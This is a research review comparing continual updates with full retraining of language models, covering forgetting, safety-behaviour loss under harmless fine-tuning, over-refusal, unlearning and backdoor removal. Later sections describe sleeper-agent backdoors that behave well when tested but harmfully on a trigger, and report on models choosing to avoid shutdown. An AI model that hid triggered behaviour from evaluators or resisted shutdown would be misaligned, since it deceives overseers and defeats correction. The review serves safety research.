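Here N is the number of background batches (1,000), drawn from ordinary pretraining text, and nᵢ is how many of them used slot i. A slot scores highly if the model uses it often on the new text and rarely on ordinary text. Training then changed the 500 slots with the highest scores, while the rest of the table and the model stayed frozen for that step.

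"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" reports an experiment in which a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and was then tested on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions that were not part of the new training. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after training a LoRA adapter and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning.

LoRA caused severe forgetting even though it freezes the old weights, because an active adapter affects old inputs as well as new ones. Removing the adapter would reverse the forgetting but also remove the new facts. Sparse memory fine-tuning is an in-place update that overwrites memory slots the model already used, yet it caused far less forgetting. Retention seems to depend more on how strongly the changed part affects old inputs than on whether the update is additive or in-place.

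The comparison is uneven because the model with the memory table started with a higher score than the ordinary one, and sparse memory used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into training steps). Lin and colleagues report that sparse memory still forgot less when all the methods used full fine-tuning's optimiser. When they instead gave full fine-tuning the optimiser that suited sparse memory, it scored at most 0.65 on the new facts, against more than 0.7 for sparse memory. At that setting, full fine-tuning scored only 0.01 on the old questions.

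The method also protects only what the background text represents. Forgetting increased when Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions as the background. A slot that matters for a rare but important behaviour could look unused, and training could then overwrite it. The table may also run out of space. At 500 slots per fact, 1,000 facts could touch up to half the table, or less if facts share slots. A much longer series of updates would have to reuse slots that already hold earlier additions.

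Most existing models have no memory tables. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of three layers in a small Qwen model with memory tables. This damaged the model, so they had to train the new tables on general instructions before teaching it anything new. Sparse updates then preserved old abilities better than full fine-tuning did. But full fine-tuning learned little of the new material in their tests, which suggests that a better-tuned version might have done better.

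### Training on the model's own outputs

Forgetting also depends on the answers a model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning uses correct answers that the developer supplies, while reinforcement learning uses answers that the model generates itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) compared the two methods by training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. When both methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often lowered them substantially.

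They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. Suppose the old model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), and the updated one gives it with probability π(y|x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The KL divergence between a model before and after an update is zero if both versions give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over prompts from the new task only, yet it predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks. A fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to measurement noise.

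A smaller experiment shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence low. A network had to answer an image of an odd handwritten digit with any odd digit, and an even one with any even digit, so "2" and "4" were both correct for an image of a 4. In supervised training, the label might be "2" even if the network was already more likely to answer "4". Reinforcement learning rewards either answer, so the network can keep giving the one it was already more likely to give. On this task, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes, which it had learned earlier.

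Reinforcement learning has no special protection beyond this. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the old network's own answers, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old knowledge because it penalises wrong answers, but a version trained on the model's own answers without penalties preserved it about equally well.

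*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) also trains a model on its own outputs, but without a reward. The model learned three skills in sequence while keeping the earlier ones. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped soon after training moved to the next.

Developers can use the KL result as an early warning, because they can measure the divergence during an update without the old data. The divergence only estimates total forgetting, though, and can't show which knowledge is at risk.

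### Erased knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

The early relearning experiments suggested that a model may still hold knowledge after it stops giving the correct answer. Researchers call this spurious forgetting. They can't distinguish it from real loss with an ordinary test, because the model answers wrongly in both cases.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

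The researchers then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so a model that had lost those facts would score close to zero. Accuracy on the tested half was nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of the new training. Most of the knowledge had survived, but the model had stopped using it to answer this type of question.

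Freezing the lowest layers during the new training reduced forgetting. Over a sequence of updates, it raised accuracy on earlier material from 11% to 44%, so more than half the answers were still wrong. The best of the other methods that store no old data reached 22%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation of how an update can hide facts without erasing them. In their simplified model, each fact has a key, a list of numbers that represents the subject of the question:

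kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

All keys share the part μ, and eᵢ is specific to fact i. If the specific parts are nearly unrelated, the overlap between any two keys is about α. Training on new facts then shifts the internal representation of every old fact by about −α times the average error gradient of the new ones. If the new answers all come from one region, such as a particular set of cities, this shift moves every old fact towards that region. The model starts to give new answers to old questions, although the differences between the old facts remain.

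The shared movement can also reverse. The network rescales its internal representations to a fixed size, so a large shared part leaves less room for the parts that identify individual facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared part interferes with them too, and further training shrinks it. Recall of the old facts then returns without any replay, but smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause lasting loss.

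Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, a language model with about 1 billion weights, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it kept falling when they were about the makers of real products. The researchers then removed the largest single direction from the total change to each weight matrix in the main layers. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. However, at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one had, so the edit did more than reverse some of the training.

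The evidence comes from one small pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues describe their simplified version as deliberately extreme. If old answers return in a recovery test without retraining on them, the knowledge was still there. Failure to recover them is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different prompt or more training might still bring them back.

### Loss of the ability to learn

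Repeated updates can also gradually make a model worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. This could eventually force a developer to retrain from scratch even if the model had forgotten nothing.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested for plasticity loss, a decline in the ability to learn, in language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on a multilingual sequence, and a separate Vietnamese task measured how well they could still learn. Models of all sizes eventually got worse at learning. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before it appeared. The same decline occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so sudden changes in the data are not the only cause. Leading models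 are far larger, and the trend may not hold at their scale.

Keeping a model's weights can be better than restarting from random ones, even after the model has lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) compared continuing to pretrain an existing language model with fully resetting its weights before the second phase of training. It confirmed a pattern it attributes to Ash and Adams (2020), in which plasticity loss gets worse the longer the first phase lasts. The reset model partly caught up as the first phase grew longer, but it never overtook the model that kept its weights, so retaining what the model had learned still helped more than starting over.

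Comparisons of continued pretraining are also fairly reassuring about whether updated models can still learn. In all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, the updated models did better on new data than the retrained ones, though each test covered only one update. When an old model learns slowly, the cause may be a low learning rate rather than lost plasticity, so a developer should try raising the rate before concluding that the model needs replacing.

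### When an external store is enough

A system can also learn without changing its weights, by keeping notes or a record of its past work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well systems learn from experience this way. In one of its six domains, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. A system that works out these quirks early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

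A strong model might score well on such a task without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every question. They calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The highest gain was 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved when it kept the full record of its earlier work in its input. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it wrote and edited itself. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive to run.

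These systems learned without any interference in their weights, but they missed most of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues also found that the systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Keeping old information, whether in the weights or in a file, can therefore do harm when the world changes. These systems did not update their weights, so the benchmark doesn't show whether training would have worked better.

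An external store probably works best for separate facts that the system can look up when needed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that document retrieval is the natural solution today for the trivia facts in their experiment. They doubt that it would work as well for reasoning or coding, where it is hard to know which past example to look up. To make a model better at programming across many unfamiliar projects, a developer may have to change its weights, and would then have to test how the update affected the model's other knowledge and abilities.

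## Retention of safety behaviour under later training

An update can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data contain nothing harmful. To study this, researchers fine-tune a safety-trained model on an ordinary task and then measure its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it complies with. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so some researchers also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests it refuses.

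### Three harmless tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks with 5,000 examples each: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They trained a LoRA adapter for each task and merged it into the model before starting the next, so each task was an in-place update. They measured attack success on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used another model to judge the answers.

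Before training on the three tasks, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests and Llama with 5.8%. Both models became less safe in all six possible task orders. On average, compliance rose to 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama.

The order of the tasks made a large difference. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% and Mistral's from 57.9% to 76.2%, although every order used the same 15,000 examples. Both models did worst when the science questions came last. Llama's rate then averaged 47.7%, compared with about 31% when summarising came last and 22% when coding did. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because Llama's result typically varied by only 2.5 percentage points when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with different random seeds.

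A developer who tested each task separately would have wrongly concluded that the science questions were the safest of the three tasks for Llama. As a first task, they raised its attack success rate only to 10.4%, while coding raised it to 30.4% and summarising to 28.7%. At the end of a sequence, however, the science questions did the most damage. Further training doesn't always make things worse. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task, though it stayed above the original 52.1%.

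The updates also made both models less likely to refuse harmless requests. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 12.3% on average, and Mistral's from 13.0% to 4.0%. The models had become more compliant in general, which made them more useful for both legitimate and harmful requests.

### Replaying refusals or copying the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested two ways of protecting the models. Both mixed the same 500 stored requests into each task, 350 harmful and 150 harmless but suspicious-sounding. Replay used supplied answers to train the model to refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. Distillation trained it to match the original model's output scores on those answers. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

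| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay made Mistral much safer than it had originally been, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless test questions. Distillation kept the rates of attack success and of refusing harmless questions near their original values. Llama therefore kept its low attack success rate but still refused too many harmless questions, and Mistral still complied with harmful requests.

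Which method is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage harmful answers do. With Mistral, replay prevents 45.7 more harmful answers than distillation per 100 harmful requests, but causes 48.3 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, replay is better as long as a harmful answer is at least slightly worse than an unnecessary refusal. If only one request in 100 is harmful, replay is better only if a harmful answer is at least about 105 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. For most products, this calculation overstates how many extra refusals replay would cause, because the harmless test questions were chosen to sound dangerous and ordinary users ask fewer questions like that.

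A developer can adjust the balance between over-refusal and attack success to some extent. When 50% of the stored requests were harmless rather than 30%, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, and attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. Another method, SafeLoRA, adjusts the weight changes after training to keep them closer to those made by safety training. On Llama, it cut attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

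Ordinary performance tests would have missed these differences. Mistral's coding score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever method the researchers used.

The experiments covered only three-task sequences and models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The harmful requests were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well the protected models would resist an attacker who kept adapting. The same pattern appeared in a smaller check on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, where attack success rose from 2.1% to 8.5% on average without protection, and replay again increased over-refusal more than distillation did.

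### Why the refusal direction is a poor guide

Testing refusals after every update takes time, so it would be useful to check the model's internal state instead. One candidate is the refusal direction, which earlier work had linked to refusals in 13 open models. To find it, researchers record the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and calculate:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

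If refusals depend on this direction, removing it should make the model comply. The researchers remove it by replacing each activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the direction before and after the updates using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. On Mistral, the direction turned by almost the same amount without protection (0.737) as with replay (0.718), but attack success was 69.6% without protection and 1.0% with replay. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly (0.976), but attack success was still 46.7%.

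The similarity score measures how much the direction changed, not whether the model became safer. Preserving the direction is useful only if the original model behaved well. Mistral complied with about half the harmful requests, so it had to change to improve.

After replay, Llama's refusals also depended much less on the direction. Removing it eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after replay. Replay may have taught Llama to refuse using another direction or layer, which this test would have missed because it removed only one direction, measured at a single layer. Other internal measures may work better, but these results are a reason to check them against actual refusals before relying on them.

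### Protecting a newly aligned model

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found that a form of distillation could keep attack success very low. They safety-trained pretrained models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful, then trained LoRA adapters on a single task. In some tests they added harmful examples to the task data, to represent a customer who uploads them to a fine-tuning service. The table shows attack success for LLaMA2-7B.

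| Method | Maths | Film-review sentiment | Code | Maths with 20% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 83.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | Not reported |
| Distillation on the new data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 55.6% |
| Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Distillation on stored examples worked much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiments than in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments on Mistral, probably because the model being copied was safer. Alssum and colleagues also used a Mistral-7B model, but they started from the pretrained version and aligned it themselves. After they trained it on maths, attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time with distillation and 83.7% without protection. The two teams used different test requests and judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable,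 but the contrast fits the idea that distillation preserves whatever the old model did.

Distillation on the new data needs no stored safety examples, but it failed when harmful examples reached 20% of that data. Its results at lower shares need checking. Alssum and colleagues report identical attack success for clean data and for data with 10% harmful examples on all three tasks, which suggests an error in one of the tables.

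Distillation on stored examples gave the better protection, with moderate side effects. It lowered the maths score from 24.8% to 22.0% on clean data, and with 10% harmful examples it raised over-refusal from 1.3% to 14.4%. It needed few safety examples, since cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Elastic weight consolidation protected less and had larger side effects. It reduced the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5% and left attack success at 44.8% after maths training.

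### Choosing which examples to train on

A developer who has no safety data can instead leave out the new examples that most damage safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each one would change the weights. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% when they used the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% when they chose examples at random, and to 5.8% when they used examples with gradients near the median.

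They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method kept the 20% of examples with gradients closest to the median. The table shows attack success averaged over the four stages.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random 20% | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
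| 20% nearest the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The results with random selection show that using less data explains part of the improvement, but not most of it on the first two models. Task performance hardly fell on LLaMA and improved on the other two. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Selection near the median increased training time by about half. Bach and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, so their results don't show whether the safer models were also less helpful.

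Training order mattered here too. With the same selection method, the attack success rate against LLaMA was 18.3% in the original order but only 1.0% and 0.8% in two others. All three orders began with the general instructions.

The examples with large gradients were often classification or closed-question tasks. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and the researchers think short answers clash with the model's usual longer style. But short answers can't be the whole explanation, because in Alssum and colleagues' experiments the sentiment task, which asks only whether a film review is positive or negative, did far less damage than maths problems with several steps of reasoning. Developers therefore can't yet judge a dataset's risk from the length of its answers.

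### Shallow safety training

One explanation for these losses is that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues made this argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using Gemma and Llama-2 models. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is:

P(answer | request) = P(y₁ | request) × P(y₂ | request, y₁) × P(y₃ | request, y₁, y₂) × …

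After the opening words "I can't help", a refusal is the natural continuation, even for a model with no safety training. Training can therefore produce refusals by making a few opening words more likely, while barely changing the probability of each later word given the words before it.

Suppose a model starts its response to harmful requests with a refusal 99% of the time, and always continues the way it began. A developer then fine-tunes it on thousands of harmless questions whose answers start helping immediately. If this lowers the chance of an opening refusal to 60%, the model will comply with 40% of harmful requests instead of 1%, even though it has learned nothing about how to cause harm. For this reason, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that protects the opening tokens from change.

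Later work suggests that safety training isn't purely shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at each position in an answer. Between positions 20 and 100, a standard method still scored 3.3, while a method that trained the model in stages scored 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states differ more clearly between harmful and harmless answers as an answer gets longer. These states may indicate that an answer is harmful even while the model continues writing it, so a developer might be able to use them to stop the model.

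### The pull of pretraining

Jiaming Ji and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards what it learned in pretraining. Bach and colleagues summarise the theory, which treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. The compression rate of a model p on a dataset D is:

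γ = H(D) / Hₚ(D)

H(D) is the smallest average number of bits needed to store the data, and Hₚ(D) is the number needed when the model makes the predictions. If a text needs at least 2 bits per word and the model needs 2.5, the compression rate is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

The theory then says that each dataset pulls on the model with a force:

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL(p‖p_D)

Here |D| is the size of the dataset, and ΔKL is the change in the KL divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset's distribution. Pretraining data are far more plentiful than safety data, so they should have a much stronger influence on the model. The theory predicts that models will resist safety training at first and tend to lose its effects later. It also predicts that a model with deeper safety training will revert faster, because it has moved further from its pretrained state.

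According to Bach and colleagues, Ji and colleagues found that models given more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad examples. Larger models also declined faster at first. Bach and colleagues' own results give the theory some support. Training on examples with large gradients left models closer to their pretrained versions than training on examples with moderate gradients did. LLaMA moved only part of the way back and remained much closer to its safety-trained version.

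The force is an analogy, since the pretraining data are usually absent during fine-tuning. The formula also makes the amount of data decisive and leaves out the order of training, the learning rate and how often examples are repeated. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, changing the training order changed the success rate of attacks on Llama by more than 30 points, and replaying 500 examples was enough to reduce the rate for Mistral to 1.0%. Elasticity may describe a general tendency, but it doesn't predict how much a particular update will damage safety behaviour.

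More safety training can also leave a model safer after an update. In *LoX* (2025), the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 33% for a model aligned with 22,500 examples and 15% for one aligned with 65,600. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that deeper training fades faster, because a model that starts out much safer can lose safety more quickly and still end up safer. The later training in *LoX* also used harmless maths problems rather than bad examples.

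The two explanations are compatible, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) supports parts of both. The researchers gave models different kinds of safety training, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models retained safe answers better when the original pretrained model already assigned those answers a high probability. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67, so this probability accounts for roughly a quarter to just under half of the variation. Training on longer stretches of the safe answer also helped. The best results came from answers that explained why a request was harmful, which were written by an instruction-tuned model. These results resemble Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when new training stays close to the outputs they would already produce.

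### Putting safety data into pretraining

If pretraining has such a strong influence, it makes sense to teach safety there too. Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed ways to do this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They rewrote harmful web pages so that a model could learn about dangerous subjects along with the reasons for caution. One format was a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive topic to a child. They also turned the most harmful pages into examples of requests and refusals, and marked harmful text with a tag.

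Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add these data. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. They trained another model only on text already considered safe. After pretraining, this model was the least safe under ordinary text generation, which suggests that removing harmful material isn't enough to teach a model how to respond to it.

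The researchers next gave all the models the same instruction and safety training, then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems. Under ordinary generation, the safest models were those that had received safety data from about 20% of the way through pretraining. Including safety data from the start of pretraining worked best with a generation method that uses the harmful-text tag to discard risky drafts. Models that started earlier also received more safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. But more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

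Pretraining can also affect how a model acts when its own goals or survival are at stake. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights. Stories and articles about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of one model's data. The researchers then asked the models to choose between acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. Before any later safety training, the model trained on these documents chose the unacceptable action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On questions on topics for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

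The advantage persisted after the models received the same instruction and preference training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the unacceptable action 9% and 34% of the time. The questions were multiple-choice and about hypothetical situations, so the results may not apply to refusals or to what a model does when it can act.

Safety data in pretraining may matter most when someone tries to remove a model's safeguards. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models trained to reflect on a text's safety in both pretraining and later training with models trained to do so only in later training. Both kinds kept the behaviour after harmless fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning was an attack, the models with safety pretraining retained the behaviour better than those without it, which lost it quickly.

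### Would full retraining be safer?

These experiments don't test whether full retraining would avoid the losses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Alssum and colleagues, and Bach and colleagues all compare ways of fine-tuning an existing model, and none includes a fully retrained model. No published experiment seems to compare updating with full retraining while giving both models the same safety training.

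The order of training makes the comparison difficult. A retrained model usually gets its safety training near the end, while in the fine-tuning experiments the ordinary tasks come after it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite earlier work on two-task sequences in which safety fell more when the ordinary task came last. A retrained model could be safer simply because its safety training was more recent. The developer of an updated model can repeat the safety training, which takes much less training than starting again. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, pretraining used about 550 billion tokens and the main round of instruction training about 4 billion, of which safety examples were only a small part.

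Under either explanation of the losses, retraining would not prevent them. If safety training changes only the first few words of an answer, retraining with the same method will produce the same weakness. If models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, a retrained model will too, and the tendency might be stronger if the developer adds more pretraining data without adding more safety data.

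Retraining allows a developer to include safety data from the beginning, which may matter for methods that depend on a harmful-text tag. But starting that early may not be necessary for most of the benefit, since Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only during the last 10% of base-model training produced most of the improvement. A developer could add such documents by continuing to pretrain an existing base model and then repeating the later stages, which would still be an in-place update.

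A fair experiment would need at least three versions of a model. One would receive an ordinary update, another the same update followed by fresh safety training, and the third would be retrained on all the data with that same safety training at the end. Researchers would measure attack success and over-refusal in each, and check whether unwanted behaviour from the old model had survived. They would then fine-tune all three on another harmless task to see whether the retrained model kept its refusals any better than the others.

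## Removability: what updates leave behind and what retraining removes

Removability matters when a developer finds a bad behaviour, fact or capability in a released model and wants it gone for good. A better test score doesn't settle the matter, because a developer can produce one in several ways:

- Suppression trains the model to stop showing something, while its weights keep most of what it needs to do so. Refusal training usually works this way.
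- Deletion takes out the part of the system that holds the unwanted thing, such as an adapter or an entry in a notes file.
- Absence means that the model never learned it.

Suppose three models all fail to answer a question about a virus. The first learned virology and then learned to refuse, the second lost its knowledge of virology when its developer removed an adapter, and the third was never trained on virology. The first may start to answer after further training on an unrelated subject, while the other two would have to learn virology.

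The case for full retraining rests on this difference. Its premises are that later training often suppresses things instead of erasing them, that whatever is suppressed can return, and that a model that never trained on the material has nothing to bring back. The conclusion is that a developer who wants something gone should train a new model without the material that taught it.

### Suppressed knowledge and how fast it returns

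*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two premises by measuring how quickly models relearn. The researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from small language models trained on Wikipedia. They treated one model with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal activations on unwanted text. They trained others from random weights without the biology articles. They then fine-tuned all of the models on text that was half biology and counted the training steps until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

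The RMU model needed 50 fine-tuning steps. A model trained without biology articles needed 325, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 350. All the models were fine-tuned on the same kind of text, so the RMU model probably needed fewer steps because it still held knowledge of biology. Zheng and colleagues also recovered facts that a model seemed to have forgotten, which is consistent with this explanation.

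Suppressed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to a Qwen3.5 model and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. The treated model scored 44.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original and 25% for guessing. Standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised its score to 78.3%.

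### Hidden behaviour after safety training

The best-known evidence about behaviour, rather than knowledge, comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the models behaved helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in other contexts, and the trigger could be a detail as ordinary as the year in the prompt.

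Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, and they then behaved well in tests but kept the fault.

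The work shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't establish that such training usually fails. Because the researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, the work also can't show how often models acquire them by accident.

Results from later experiments are more mixed. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defence for developers who know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. The developer trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains it out, hoping to remove the original as well. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the old trigger still worked at least partly or set off the new behaviour instead. After the second step, the original behaviour appeared in fewer than 5% of triggered tests in 35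 of 40 runs.

Good behaviour after this treatment didn't always mean that the backdoor had gone. Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger in the intermediate layers of one model that behaved normally again. They could check their results because they had planted the backdoors themselves, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell the 35 successes from the five failures.

The first premise therefore holds for only some backdoors. Retraining may not be a better remedy, because the new model can also learn the backdoor if the data that planted it are still in the training set. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may not know which data to leave out.

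### Training without the material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the third premise. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out biology used as a stand-in for information about biological weapons.

Their filter began with a list of key terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. The researchers discarded the roughly 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained enough of these terms to be flagged. For the final phase of training, they also tried a milder version, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared many of them, so they removed only about 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier had 44% precision at 98% recall, so at that setting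 more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models trained on all the data and then given circuit breaking, a method that uses LoRA adapters to scramble how a model processes harmful text. The two approaches looked similar at first, since both greatly reduced scores on WMDP-Bio questions and had little effect on general knowledge.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't rise. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the missing subject itself for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. This is close to a direct comparison between an additive update and full retraining, and retraining removed the knowledge far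 more durably.

The protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

A model can also use information that is missing from its weights if someone supplies it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, so the two methods complement each other. But every defence failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text. A model that can search the web might therefore find information that its developer kept out of its weights.

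Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini and colleagues' work on safety pretraining and found that filtering out harmful text didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt. They hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity, or willingness to help with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. A developer who retrains to remove such a tendency may find no particular documents to leave out.

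### What a replacement can inherit

A replacement model can pick up its predecessor's faults from text the older model wrote, as in distillation. Developers can filter out examples that visibly show a fault, but *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, found that a trait can pass between models through data unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model with a particular trait, such as an obsession with cats, continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats too.

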